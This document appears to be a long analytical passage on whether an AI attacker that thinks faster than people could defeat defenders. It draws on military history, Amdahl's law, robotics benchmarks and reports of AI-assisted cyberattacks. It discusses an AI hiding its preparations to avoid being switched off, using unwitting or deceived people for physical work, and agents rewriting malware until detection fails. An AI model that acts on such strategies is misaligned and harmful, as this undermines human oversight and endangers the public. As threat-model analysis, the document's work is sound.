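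Most concealed attackers would eventually have to reveal themselves, because an attacker that controls nothing openly has not yet stopped anyone from switching it off. A hidden build-up helps the attacker by leaving it less to do in the open. Suppose an attacker needs 200 days of work to gain a decisive advantage, and the defenders need a day to respond once they discover it. If the attacker can hide all but the last 12 hours, it wins before they respond. If the last ten days have to happen in plain view, for example because the attacker must build or move large numbers of machines, the defenders have nine days left after their first response.

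## The case that faster thinking would not bring equally fast action

How long an attacker has to operate in plain view depends largely on its physical work, such as building machines, moving them and waiting for results. Sceptics argue that faster thinking would do little to shorten that work. Weisiger (2025) made this case for wars between states in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He considers a country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Weisiger expects such a country to make better and faster decisions than its enemies, but sees limits to what it would gain from either.

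### The cheapest route

Armies avoid being predictable, so in Weisiger's view even a perfect planner would lose much of the time. In the earlier choice between a road and a swamp, the best strategy succeeded only about 41 percent of the time. A more intelligent attacker would do no better unless it learned which route the defender was guarding or found a third route.

Modern firepower also makes it dangerous for an army to mass, while defenders can spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AGI might find the route through prepared defences with the fewest losses, but Weisiger thinks this route "would still be far from free". Suppose an attacker has five routes, on which it would lose 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of its force. Picking the best route instead of choosing at random would save a fifth of its force on average, but the attacker would still lose 30 percent.

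*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, suggests that better planning could matter more than this. If one side can plan seven moves ahead and its opponent only six, it can set traps that close on the seventh move. The opponent can't avoid them, because the moves that lead into them look attractive to anyone planning only six moves ahead. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, a small improvement in planning could sometimes have a large effect.

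Weisiger accepts that an AGI could also fight faster than people, for example by using swarms of drones to overwhelm local defences. But in Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and netting. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target, so an army that relied on AGI would need constant replacements. If it has 10,000 drones, loses 1,000 a day and receives 200 new ones daily, it can sustain those losses for 12 or 13 days. After that, it can use only the 200 that arrive each day. Faster decisions might win the battle before then, but they might only use up the drones sooner.

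Some of Weisiger's other limits apply less to an AI that attacks people for its own ends. The United States had enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. An AI that only needed to stop people from switching it off might not care how they governed themselves. It would still have to replace lost equipment and deal with countermeasures.

### Amdahl's law

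The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the running time. The same arithmetic applies to an attack made up of thinking and physical steps. If thinking takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole attack becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

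Suppose a 100-day campaign consists of 20 days of thinking and 80 of building, moving and waiting. If the attacker thinks 1,000 times faster, the 20 days shrink to about half an hour, but the campaign still takes 80 days. If 95 of the 100 days were thinking, the same speedup would cut the campaign to about five days.

| Days of thinking in a 100-day campaign | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
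|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82 days | 80.2 days | 80.0 days |
| 50 | 55 days | 50.5 days | 50.1 days |
| 80 | 28 days | 20.8 days | 20.1 days |
| 95 | 14.5 days | 6.0 days | 5.1 days |

In the top row, almost all the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. So it hardly matters whether AI will think 10 or 10,000 times faster than people, which was a large part of the disagreement about transistors and neurons. The share of the work that has to happen in the physical world matters much more.

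That share is high in ordinary military operations. The headquarters in the earlier example took 24 hours to respond to an attack, but spent only six of them interpreting reports, deciding and writing orders. If it had done all this instantly, it would still have needed 18 hours for reports to arrive and the reserve to move.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Science offers some evidence about these shares, because AI already does a good deal of scientists' thinking while many of their tests still happen in laboratories. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested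 hypotheses, while about 25 percent had a shrinking one.

Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist who wants to know what a new protein does has to make it and test it.

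OpenAI's recent work on proteins needed physical testing. Its GPT-6 models designed new proteins meant to attach to particular targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. But a laboratory can test many designs at once, so 20 designs can take one round of testing instead of twenty. If each design has, say, an independent 10 percent chance of working, the batch has an 88 percent chance of containing at least one that works.

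*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that AI can also make a slow laboratory more productive by choosing better experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and one in ten is right. If AI triples the number of ideas, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month and the backlog grows. But if AI picks ideas that are right two times in ten, the laboratory makes two discoveries a month while working at the same speed. So far, people have made much of this choice themselves. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes one project in which experts still decided which of the AI's ideas to test in the laboratory.

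*How scientists use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) combines data from 207,000 research sessions with an economic model to estimate how far such gains could go. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives the results for statistics and computer science. Research output in these fields would roughly double with current AI, and would rise at most 15- to 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. These are scenarios, not forecasts. Under Amdahl's law, a ceiling of that size corresponds to physical steps taking 6 or 7 percent of the time, and most sciences need far more laboratory work than statistics does.

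Projects can also stall for reasons unrelated to laboratories. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists access to its coding agent. After six months they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper.

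*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98 percent of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, although all the respondents belonged to a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Even if these scientists are right, the sceptics' case holds as long as the whole process speeds up much less than the thinking does.

### What AI-controlled robots can do

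An AI attacker could avoid some of these delays if it had reliable robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported on a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

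If a job has five steps and each succeeds 61 percent of the time, a robot that gets one try at each will finish the job only 8 percent of the time. With three tries at each step, it will finish 74 percent of the time. An unreliable robot can therefore be useful when mistakes do no lasting damage, but the retries make it slower.

Real machines under AI control can be very slow. In *DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, language models drove a Toyota Corolla around a course of traffic cones about 135 metres long, while a person sat ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra got halfway on its first attempt and finished on its second in 5 minutes 22 seconds, an average of 1.5 kilometres an hour, well below walking pace. The models were general-purpose and issued one command at a time. Specialized driving systems are much faster, but an attacker would need a specialized system for each kind of work.

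General AI models seem weakest at handling objects. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, reports a simulated contest in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76 percent overall, the best of four leading models. The models beat specialized robot software at following instructions and judging space, but all four did worse than it at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

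### Waiting to see what the opponent does

An attacker often can't choose its next move until it sees how the opponent has reacted to the last one. Suppose a campaign has ten rounds, each with one day of planning and four days of acting and observing the response. The campaign takes 50 days, and it would still take 40 if planning took no time.

A fast attacker would still have to wait to see how its opponent responded, even if it had planned for every response in advance. If the opponent has three plausible responses in each round, ten rounds allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sequences of responses, and an AI might prepare for all of them before it starts.

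John Boyd's ideal attacker moves again before the defender has responded, but it still needs to know whether its own last move worked. In one test, the robot contest's organizers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its mark. Its success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and its average time rose from 32 minutes to 58. The model also made more than twice as many planning decisions, but the extra planning did not make up for the missing feedback.

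AI used in laboratory work also depends on physical experiments and human labor. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient, but it needed several rounds of experiments and had to wait for the results of each. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a more automated project in which a unit conversion error produced a plate that contained only two sugars and therefore no protein. People still had to handle the chemicals and help improve the procedures.

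The wait for feedback varies widely. An attacker who tries a stolen password learns within a second whether it works. It may take weeks to learn whether a bribed official has kept quiet, or whether a government has noticed something and is secretly preparing a response. An attacker can skip the wait if its next move would work against any response, but few moves would.

### Plans that need little physical work

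Amdahl's law applies when someone speeds up a fixed plan. The best reply to the sceptics is probably that a faster thinker may choose a different plan.

Suppose an attacker has two plans. The first needs 20 days of thinking and 80 days of physical work, and the second needs 2,000 days of thinking but only 10 days of physical work. People would choose the first, which takes them 100 days, over the second, which takes them five and a half years. For an attacker that thinks 1,000 times faster, the first plan takes about 80 days and the second takes 12. Estimates based on how people fight wars would therefore overstate how much physical work such an attacker needs, because people have had little reason to develop plans that require centuries of thought.

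The reply works only if such a plan exists. Cyberattacks are the obvious candidate, and Weisiger considers them the area where AGI is most likely to far outperform people. But he also notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even though Russia has had strong reasons to try in Ukraine. Some critical systems are also air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, and an AGI would have no reliable way to reach them.

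Digital work can also be hard to see. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make major scientific discoveries inside a data centre with little for outsiders to observe. Military research used to need many people and large facilities, which gave rival states some warning. If an attacker could do most of its research out of sight, defenders might not notice it until the physical work began. They would then have 80 days' warning, the length of the attacker's physical work, or less if some of that work looked like ordinary business.

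### Using people and better robots

An attacker without robots can get people to do its physical work. Holden Karnofsky suggested that AI systems could bribe, deceive or threaten them. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, but a courier or a laboratory technician can help the attacker by doing a normal job for normal pay, without knowing its purpose.

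Hiring people gets around the limits of robots, but it doesn't make trucks drive or concrete set any faster. It also raises the risk of discovery. If each recruit has a 1 percent chance of becoming suspicious and alerting someone, the chance that at least one of 100 recruits will do so is 63 percent. The attacker could reduce this risk by using fewer people, but the work would then take longer.

Robots may eventually remove this trade-off. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot-control benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. At that pace, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year, for about $12 per task. Three months of data is little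 to base a forecast on, and Playground adds that robots are still slow and fail at most real-world tasks. But anyone who relies on clumsy robots for protection has to expect them to become less clumsy.

### Defenders have bottlenecks too

Physical delays protect defenders only if the attacker faces longer ones. In a scenario by Pruet and colleagues, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, detection would have made advances that would have taken a century at the old rate, and the last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have been deployed. An attacker would still have to build the new sensors and put them in the sea, but that might take much less time than replacing a fleet.

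Even a modest gain in speed can decide a close race. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days of thinking and 80 of physical work, while the defenders need 30 days to notice the attack and decide how to respond, then 60 to act. The defenders finish in 90 days and stop the attack ten days before it would have succeeded. If the attacker's thinking time falls to almost nothing, it finishes in about 80 days and wins, although its campaign is only a fifth shorter. If the defenders then use AI to notice and decide in five days, they finish in 65 and stop the attack again.

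Whether they could do so depends on more than having the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. An AI attacker has no staff to retrain or procedures to replace. Defenders who have equally good AI but still need 25 days of meetings before acting on its warnings would finish in 85 days at best, five days too late.

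## What land campaigns show about speed and recovery

A defender who responds five days late loses only if they cannot undo what the attacker has achieved by then. Land campaigns are a good test of this because many continued for months or years after a fast breakthrough. Some defenders collapsed within weeks, while others lost whole armies and recovered, usually because they still had troops and territory behind the broken front.

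### France, 1940

Germany beat France despite being outnumbered, with 135 divisions and 2,400 tanks against about 150 Allied divisions and 4,000 tanks. On 10 May the Germans attacked the Netherlands and Belgium, and the best Allied armies moved north to meet them. Meanwhile, seven armoured divisions with some 1,500 tanks drove through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes columns that stretched back 100 miles, with frequent traffic jams.

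*The German Armored Army*, a wartime study by the US War Department, described the German method as threatening the enemy's wings to draw off its most mobile reserves, then massing against a weak point in the centre. France's main strategic reserve, the Seventh Army, had gone to the Netherlands.

The weak point was Sedan, on the river Meuse. As late as 7 May, General Charles Huntziger, whose army held the sector, had ruled out an attack there. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, the defences had a 1.5-kilometre gap with no bunkers just where the Germans made their main effort.

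French commanders expected the Germans to stop at the river for several days to bring up heavy artillery, but the Germans used dive bombers instead. On the afternoon of 13 May, after hours of air attack, infantry and engineers from three armoured divisions began crossing in rubber boats. One French reserve division held most of the sector, so the Germans had roughly three times as many divisions there. Jennings (2024) notes in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France* that several crossings still came close to failing. According to Weapons and Warfare, when Huntziger heard that 40 Germans were across, he replied that there would be 40 prisoners. That evening many of the defenders fled after reports of German tanks behind them, although no German tank had yet crossed the river.

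The next 15 hours or so were probably France's best chance. German tanks did not cross in large numbers until the morning of 14 May. General Lafontaine, who commanded the division at Sedan, had infantry and two battalions of light tanks for a counterattack, but they did not attack until about seven that morning, when they ran into newly arrived German tanks. If they had attacked at midnight, they would have met tired infantry with few weapons that could stop a tank. General Flavigny had a stronger force, including an armoured division, but he spread its tanks along a long defensive line and put off his attack until 15 May. By then General Heinz Guderian had turned two of his three armoured divisions west, toward the Channel.

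Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* calls slowness the most striking feature of the French response. The French expected the Germans to tire and outrun their supplies, as they had in March 1918, and thought there was time to plug the gap. But this time the German armoured group carried much of what it needed. Jennings reports that the high command gave it three extra truck units with 4,800 tons of supplies.

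Lafontaine's delay was not unusual by the standards of other armies. Hamilton (1986), in *"Maneuver Warfare" Revisited*, reports how long American commanders in the early 1980s said they needed to have troops ready to start after receiving a mission. The median answers were 12 hours for a brigade, 24 for a division and 72 for a corps. Those times include normal planning, and an emergency would shorten them. Even so, a defender who took one night to organize a counterattack was hardly incompetent, but the attack at Sedan left less time than that.

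Guderian's superiors feared that the French would cut off his long column, and they ordered him to halt on 17 May. He obtained permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and kept going with most of his corps. On 20 May his leading tanks reached the Channel coast, about 250 kilometres from Sedan, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. The newly appointed French commander-in-chief, General Maxime Weygand, cancelled his predecessor's order for a counterattack and did not issue his own until 22 May. A British attack near Arras on 21 May badly alarmed the Germans but involved only two tank battalions.

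The breakthrough did not end the campaign. Some 338,000 Allied soldiers escaped by sea from Dunkirk, and the Germans had to launch a second offensive on 5 June. France then had about 60 divisions left to face more than 100 German ones. The French held out for several days in places, in deeper positions than those at Sedan, but they had almost no reserves. France signed an armistice on 22 June, while Britain, protected by the Channel, kept fighting.

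### How much of it was luck

*The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the official German history of the campaign, argues that the victory was far from inevitable, and that both sides had sound armies and sound plans but the outcome depended on how they carried them out (Frieser, 2013; first published in 1995). Karl-Heinz Frieser, an army historian, told CBS News that the high command had expected "a repeat of the long struggle of World War I". The dash to the Channel began when Guderian broke out of the Sedan bridgehead against instructions. Farther north, at Houx, German soldiers crossed the Meuse over a weir and a canal lock that the French had left intact because two units could not agree on which of them should destroy the crossing.

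The Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* likewise rejects the idea that Germany had designed a "Blitzkrieg" in advance, and traces that idea to Liddell Hart and to Guderian's memoir, two sources whose reliability historians dispute. But Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, a polemical reply to Frieser, reasonably objects that chance would not have favored one side so consistently. The German army trained its officers to seize opportunities without waiting for orders, and it had put radios in its tanks so they could act together.

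Both accounts can be right. Training explains why German officers exploited mistakes so well, but it doesn't explain the intact weir or the gap in the bunkers. An attacker using the same plan might well have lost at the river against a defender who made fewer mistakes or corrected them a few hours sooner.

### The Soviet Union, 1941

A year later Germany attacked the Soviet Union with similar methods and even greater surprise, since Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings. About three million German soldiers faced a somewhat smaller force in the Soviet border districts, and their advantage was much larger where their armour struck. They surrounded several Soviet armies near Minsk within about a week and reached Smolensk by mid-July, having covered roughly the distance from Sedan to Bordeaux. By the end of the year they had taken more than three million prisoners, more than the entire force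 that had faced them in June.

France had lost the war after one such encirclement. The Soviet Union lost armies at Minsk, Smolensk, Kyiv and Vyazma, and still had more soldiers at the front in December than in June. It had called up about five million reservists in the first weeks, and more armies were already on their way from the interior when the invasion began. In August General Franz Halder noted in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had so far counted 360. Many of the new divisions were badly trained and did not last long. But defeating each one took time and used up fuel and vehicles, which the Germans struggled to replace over long, poor roads.

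The Germans also had to choose between targets. In late August Hitler sent armour south from the Moscow front to help surround the Soviet armies near Kyiv. This produced the largest encirclement of the war but delayed the attack on Moscow until the autumn. That attack reached its culminating point in early December, close to the city. Fresh Soviet armies then drove the Germans back 100 kilometres or more.

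This recovery was possible only because the Soviet Union had reserves, factories and a working government beyond the German army's reach. Millions of people died in the process. A smaller country that lost the same amount of ground would have had no territory left in which to recover.

With time to prepare, the Soviets stopped a similar attack much sooner. They learned months in advance that Germany planned to attack at Kursk in July 1943. Hamilton describes eight defensive belts with a total depth of 200 miles, with 11 anti-tank guns per kilometre and 1.5 mines per metre. The Germans got no farther than the first few belts and gave up within two weeks. In the offensives that followed, the Soviets massed ten times the German strength at their breakthrough points. Hamilton thinks the theory of faster decision cycles explains the German success against France fairly well, but cannot explain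 these slower, heavier Soviet victories.

### Three campaigns in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began with an attempt to win in days. Helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, to open it for transport aircraft, while columns advanced on the capital from the north. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, later estimated that the Russians outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to 1, because Ukraine had expected the main attack in the east.

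The plan was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. *Tales of the Unexpected Russian Surprise?* lists several Soviet and Russian operations between 1968 and 2014 that struck deep behind enemy lines, from Czechoslovakia to Crimea, and describes the Hostomel airport assault as an exception in a mostly successful record. Ukrainian troops counterattacked within hours and shelled the runway, so the transport aircraft could not land. The Russians took the airport the next day but had lost the chance of a sudden seizure. Ukrainians blew up bridges and flooded the valley of the Irpin, a small river that shields Kyiv from the north-west. The Russian columns, stuck on a few roads and short of supplies, withdrew about five weeks after the invasion began.

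Ukraine's attack east of Kharkiv that September was more successful. Five brigades broke through a thin line of demoralised troops and reached the Oskil River in two days. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Garrett and Hoffman report that Ukraine recaptured about 3,000 square kilometres in six days, and they call the operation a classic case of dislocation. Ukraine had spent weeks advertising an offensive at Kherson, in the south, and Russia had moved some of its best units there. A Russian-installed official claimed that the attackers outnumbered the defenders eight to one, though he had good reason to exaggerate.

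Anthony King, a professor of war studies who had declared in 2020 that maneuver was dead, examined the Kharkiv attack for the British military site Wavell Room. He accepted that maneuver was still possible, but argued that months of urban fighting had enabled this attack by wearing the Russians down and tying up their troops elsewhere. The Russians also gave up Kupiansk and Izium, two towns where determined defenders could have forced a long siege. King's explanation fits the speed of the collapse, though it implies a smaller role for the deception that Garrett and Hoffman emphasize. After the defeat, Russia called up 300,000 men and formed a new line farther east within weeks.

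In June 2023 Ukraine attacked in the south, hoping to reach the Sea of Azov. The Russians had anticipated the attack's general direction and spent months digging trenches and laying minefields across the route. Ukrainian brigades lost many of their new Western vehicles in the first week and switched to small infantry attacks. They advanced about ten kilometres near the village of Robotyne in three months. By August Russia had brought in an airborne division from the east to hold the sector.

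| Campaign | Local force ratio | Surprise | Depth of the defence | Reserves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan, 1940 | About 3 to 1 in divisions | High | Shallow, with gaps in the bunkers | First attack after 15 hours, armoured division after two days | France surrendered in six weeks |
| Soviet frontier, 1941 | Near even overall, far higher where armour struck | Very high | Weak at the border, but with armies far behind it | New armies arrived for months | Soviet counterattack in December |
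| Kyiv, 2022 | 12 to 1 by one estimate | High in place and scale | Few troops, but rivers and a large city | Within hours at the airport | Russian withdrawal |
| Kharkiv, 2022 | Up to 8 to 1 by a Russian-side claim | High | One thin line | Too late to hold the main towns | Large gains, then a new front |
| Southern Ukraine, 2023 | No reliable figure | Very low | Several fortified belts | Close to the front from the start | About 10 km gained |

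### Deep and shallow defences

The political scientist Stephen Biddle explains much of this variation by how each side uses its troops, which he argued matters more to breakthroughs than new weapons do, in *Military Power* (2004) and a 2022 article on Ukraine for War on the Rocks. If a defender puts most of its force in a shallow forward line, a skilled attacker who gets through will find little behind it. If the defender has several positions, one behind another, and a large reserve, the attacker must fight through each one. As it advances, its losses mount, its flanks lengthen, and it gets farther from its artillery and supplies while the defender's reserve moves up.

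Depth gives a slow defender time. If an attacker fights its way forward at 5 kilometres a day, a defence 10 kilometres deep delays it for two days and one 40 kilometres deep for eight. A reserve that needs three days to arrive would be a day late in the first case and five days early in the second, even if the defender's headquarters were equally slow in both. Layered defences in computing are based on a similar idea.

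*Breakthroughs* (Posen, Heginbotham and colleagues, 2009) provides figures for comparing two Allied offensives in Normandy in July 1944. Goodwood was a British attack near Caen, and Cobra was an American attack farther west that led to the liberation of most of France. The paper converts the units on both sides into equivalent battalions.

| | Goodwood | Cobra |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ratio of battalions before the attack | 2.1 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
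| German battalions in reserve, first day | 13 | 6.9 |
| Second day | 13 | 0.6 |
| Third day | 11 | 0 |
| Allied penetration after one day | 7 km | 2 km |
| After three days | 8 km | 18 km |

The British at Goodwood went farther on the first day than the Americans at Cobra, but then hardly moved. The Americans started slowly, but by the third day the Germans had no reserves left to stop them. Biddle's theory would predict this, and Goodwood is one of the cases in his book. But the two battles also differed in other ways. The Americans had nearly 18 times as many tanks as the Germans, while the British had about three times as many, and Posen and colleagues think the German commander at Cobra made serious mistakes.

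The same data include part of the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. On the first day, one German armoured corps had 21 battalions in action against two American ones. By the third day the Americans had 22 battalions in the area, and the Germans had lost their overall advantage. They had advanced 16 kilometres by then. The offensive eventually went much farther but stopped short of the Meuse.

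Biddle's theory has an advantage over most accounts of maneuver warfare, because a researcher can measure the depth of a defence and the size of its reserve before the battle. The failed attack on Kyiv fits the theory less well. Ukraine had few troops north of the city and no deep fortified zone, but the attackers coordinated their infantry, tanks and artillery badly. The theory allows for this because it also requires the attacker to be skilled, but a researcher who can cite either condition can more easily explain a result afterwards.

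### Drones and constant surveillance

Since 2023, drones have made it much harder for an attacker to mass troops unseen. Small Wars Journal's *Operational-Level Maneuver* (2026), by the German officer Marc-Andre Walther, describes zones 15 to 20 kilometres deep along the Ukrainian front in which drones can find and strike almost anything that moves. An armoured column driving at 20 kilometres an hour would spend up to an hour in such a zone before reaching the main defences. Russian doctrine provides for layered defences up to 200 kilometres deep, so an attacker who breaches the first belt has usually gained little ground. As of June 2026, attacks in Ukraine often involved a battalion or less.

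Attackers could still achieve surprise where defenders had neglected their defences. In August 2024 Ukrainian brigades crossed into Russia's Kursk region, where conscripts and border guards held a weak line, and took about 1,000 square kilometres within two weeks. Russia recovered nearly all of it by the following spring, with help from North Korean troops.

Walther thinks armies can restore maneuver by moving interceptor drones, jammers and air defence along with the attacking force to protect it. He compares the present to 1914. Garrett and Hoffman also note that defence had the advantage in 1863, 1904 and 1914, and that armies later found ways to attack again. But restoring maneuver on the Western Front took almost four years, too long for an attacker who needs to win quickly. Their 2023 article, written before the outcome of that year's offensive was clear, presented Ukraine's plan as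 one that would satisfy Liddell Hart.

In *Manoeuvre Warfare in the Baltic*, Milevski (2024) argues that the case for fixed defences grows stronger as it becomes harder to cross a battlefield intact. Estonia alone plans about 600 bunkers along its border with Russia, each for ten soldiers. He also argues that theorists of mobile defence tend to ignore the civilians left behind when a defender gives up ground to gain time. Russian atrocities in occupied Ukrainian towns have made this unacceptable to the Baltic states. Western armies typically expect a defensive zone to be 10 to 50 kilometres deep. A small country may be unable to give up that much ground, even if the depth would make a breakthrough easier to contain.

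### Larger samples

A few campaigns can't show how often surprise or numbers decide a battle. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) used a US Army database of 660 battles fought between 1600 and 1982, and compared the two sides' numbers in 552 of them, grouped into 17 wars. Attackers tended to win more often as their numerical advantage grew, but the ratio was a poor predictor of the outcome of any single battle.

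The Posen study used a much smaller sample of five battles, split into eight attacks, and measured how far the attacker's line moved forward each day. Attackers advanced faster when they had a larger advantage among the troops actually fighting that day. The ratio of all the forces in the area explained little, and the number of defenders per kilometre of front made no clear difference. These results support the logic of concentration in the ten-sector example. However, the study compared only about 20 days of fighting, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and successive days of one battle are not independent evidence.

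Estimates of the effect of surprise vary widely. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy calculated that complete surprise could more than double a force's combat power, according to Woodford (2017), in *Human Factors In Warfare*. The British analyst Jim Storr put the effect above that of a ten-to-one advantage in numbers, but this figure comes from a reader's comment on the Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities* (2019), and the commenter had not seen the study that seemed to lie behind it. Both estimates are far larger than the effect in Davis's RAND model. Some of the gap may come from scale, since surprise can paralyse a company for the few minutes that decide its fight, while an army has days to recover.

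None of these figures measures recovery. In a US Army monograph, Clark studied four campaigns in which the attacker achieved operational surprise: France in 1940, Normandy and the Ardennes in 1944, and Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973. The attackers won in France and Normandy. The Germans lost in the Ardennes, and in 1973 Israeli forces recovered, crossed the canal themselves and surrounded an Egyptian army.

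### Cases that advocates choose

Hamilton complained that supporters of maneuver warfare describe their examples selectively. They admire the Israeli crossing of the canal, but it depended on a stubborn static defence against Syria in the north, which gave Israel time to mobilize. At Cannae, Hannibal used more of his troops to hold the Roman advance than to surround it. Enthusiasts for German tactics tend to ignore the war after about the summer of 1943. Critics can be selective too, since someone who studied only Kursk and the 2023 offensive would conclude that fast attacks never work.

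Even official research can leave out failed attacks. *A Study of Breakthrough Operations*, a 1976 study for the US government that the Nautilus Institute released in 2012, examined twelve breakthroughs in detail. The Dupuy Institute counts 14 operations "in which breakthroughs occurred", but in either case the sample excludes failures. If, for example, 12 of 14 successful attackers and 30 of 35 failed attackers achieved surprise, a study of only the successes would make surprise look essential, even though it was equally common among the failures.

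Posen and colleagues reduced the problem by including failures and by choosing armies of roughly similar skill, so that one side's incompetence would not fully explain the outcomes. The Dupuy Institute's *Analysis of Force Ratios using the Campaign Data Base (CaDB)* (2024) uses a broader sample. It classifies 94 of 196 army-level operations by outcome, starting with limited actions that achieved no breakthrough, and examines what attackers need for a good chance of a breakthrough. To show whether speed wins wars, a researcher would also have to check whether the defender formed a new line in the months after each operation.

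## What AI-assisted cyberattacks show about the time defenders have

Armies take days to exploit a breakthrough, so land campaigns are weak evidence about contests that last only hours. Computer networks are a better test, because attackers already use AI while defenders still need people to approve many responses. Most of these attackers are criminals or spies who use AI as a tool, so their attacks are evidence about speed but not about what an AI with its own aims would attempt.

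### Three hours against several weeks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how quickly some attackers worked when they misused the company's models. One started with a single stolen developer token, a piece of data that lets software sign in, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Another broke into a software supplier and copied login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. That averages less than an hour per company, but the attacker did not have to break into each one because the supplier held the tokens.

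People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Some of the work also stayed slow, as when a Russian-speaking espionage group spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so three hours is not a typical time. But the method has spread quickly. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organizations and got into a few of them, according to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025). Within a year, Anthropic was finding lone criminals who used much the same method.

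Attackers also move quickly once a flaw becomes public. The security company Darktrace saw automated attacks on one flaw within days of its disclosure, and attackers broke into one vulnerable machine less than 120 seconds after it went online. Jones (2026), a Darktrace executive, adds that attacks often begin before a flaw appears in the public catalogues that defenders consult. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, so it has reason to emphasize them, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also warned that owners of computer systems "already face a race" over known flaws.

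Defenders usually take much longer. Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches, found that the typical intrusion it examined in 2024 had lasted 11 days before anyone noticed. In its 2025 report on breaches, Verizon found that organizations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and had fully repaired only about 54 percent of those flaws within the year. Averages also don't show how widely organizations differ. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes many that rely on old software and have few security staff.

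Even a defender who has noticed an attack may need permission to respond. In *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, Saxton (2026) writes that a new rule for detecting an attack takes weeks to go live in government and defence systems, though the software could often accept it in minutes. Saxton attributes the delay to reviews, which exist because a bad change can shut down an important service, and to uncertainty about who may approve a change without a meeting. This account is based on one practitioner's experience rather than on measurements.

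### When the attacker rebuilds its tools

Defenders could once slow an attacker by learning to detect its malware, because the attacker then had to stop and write a new version. The Russian-speaking group automated this step with AI agents, which checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote it until the products no longer did.

In a simple model, the attacker needs *R* days to rebuild its software and defenders need *D* days to put a new detection rule into use. If defenders notice each new version at once, they block the attacker for *R* out of every *R* + *D* days.

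| Time to rebuild | Time to deploy a rule | Share of the time the attacker is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21 days | 40% |
| 1 day | 21 days | 5% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 4% |

As in John Boyd's theory, the ratio of the attacker's time to the defender's matters more than either time alone. Defenders who cut their time from three weeks to a day regain what they lost, but they lose it again if the attacker cuts its own time to an hour.

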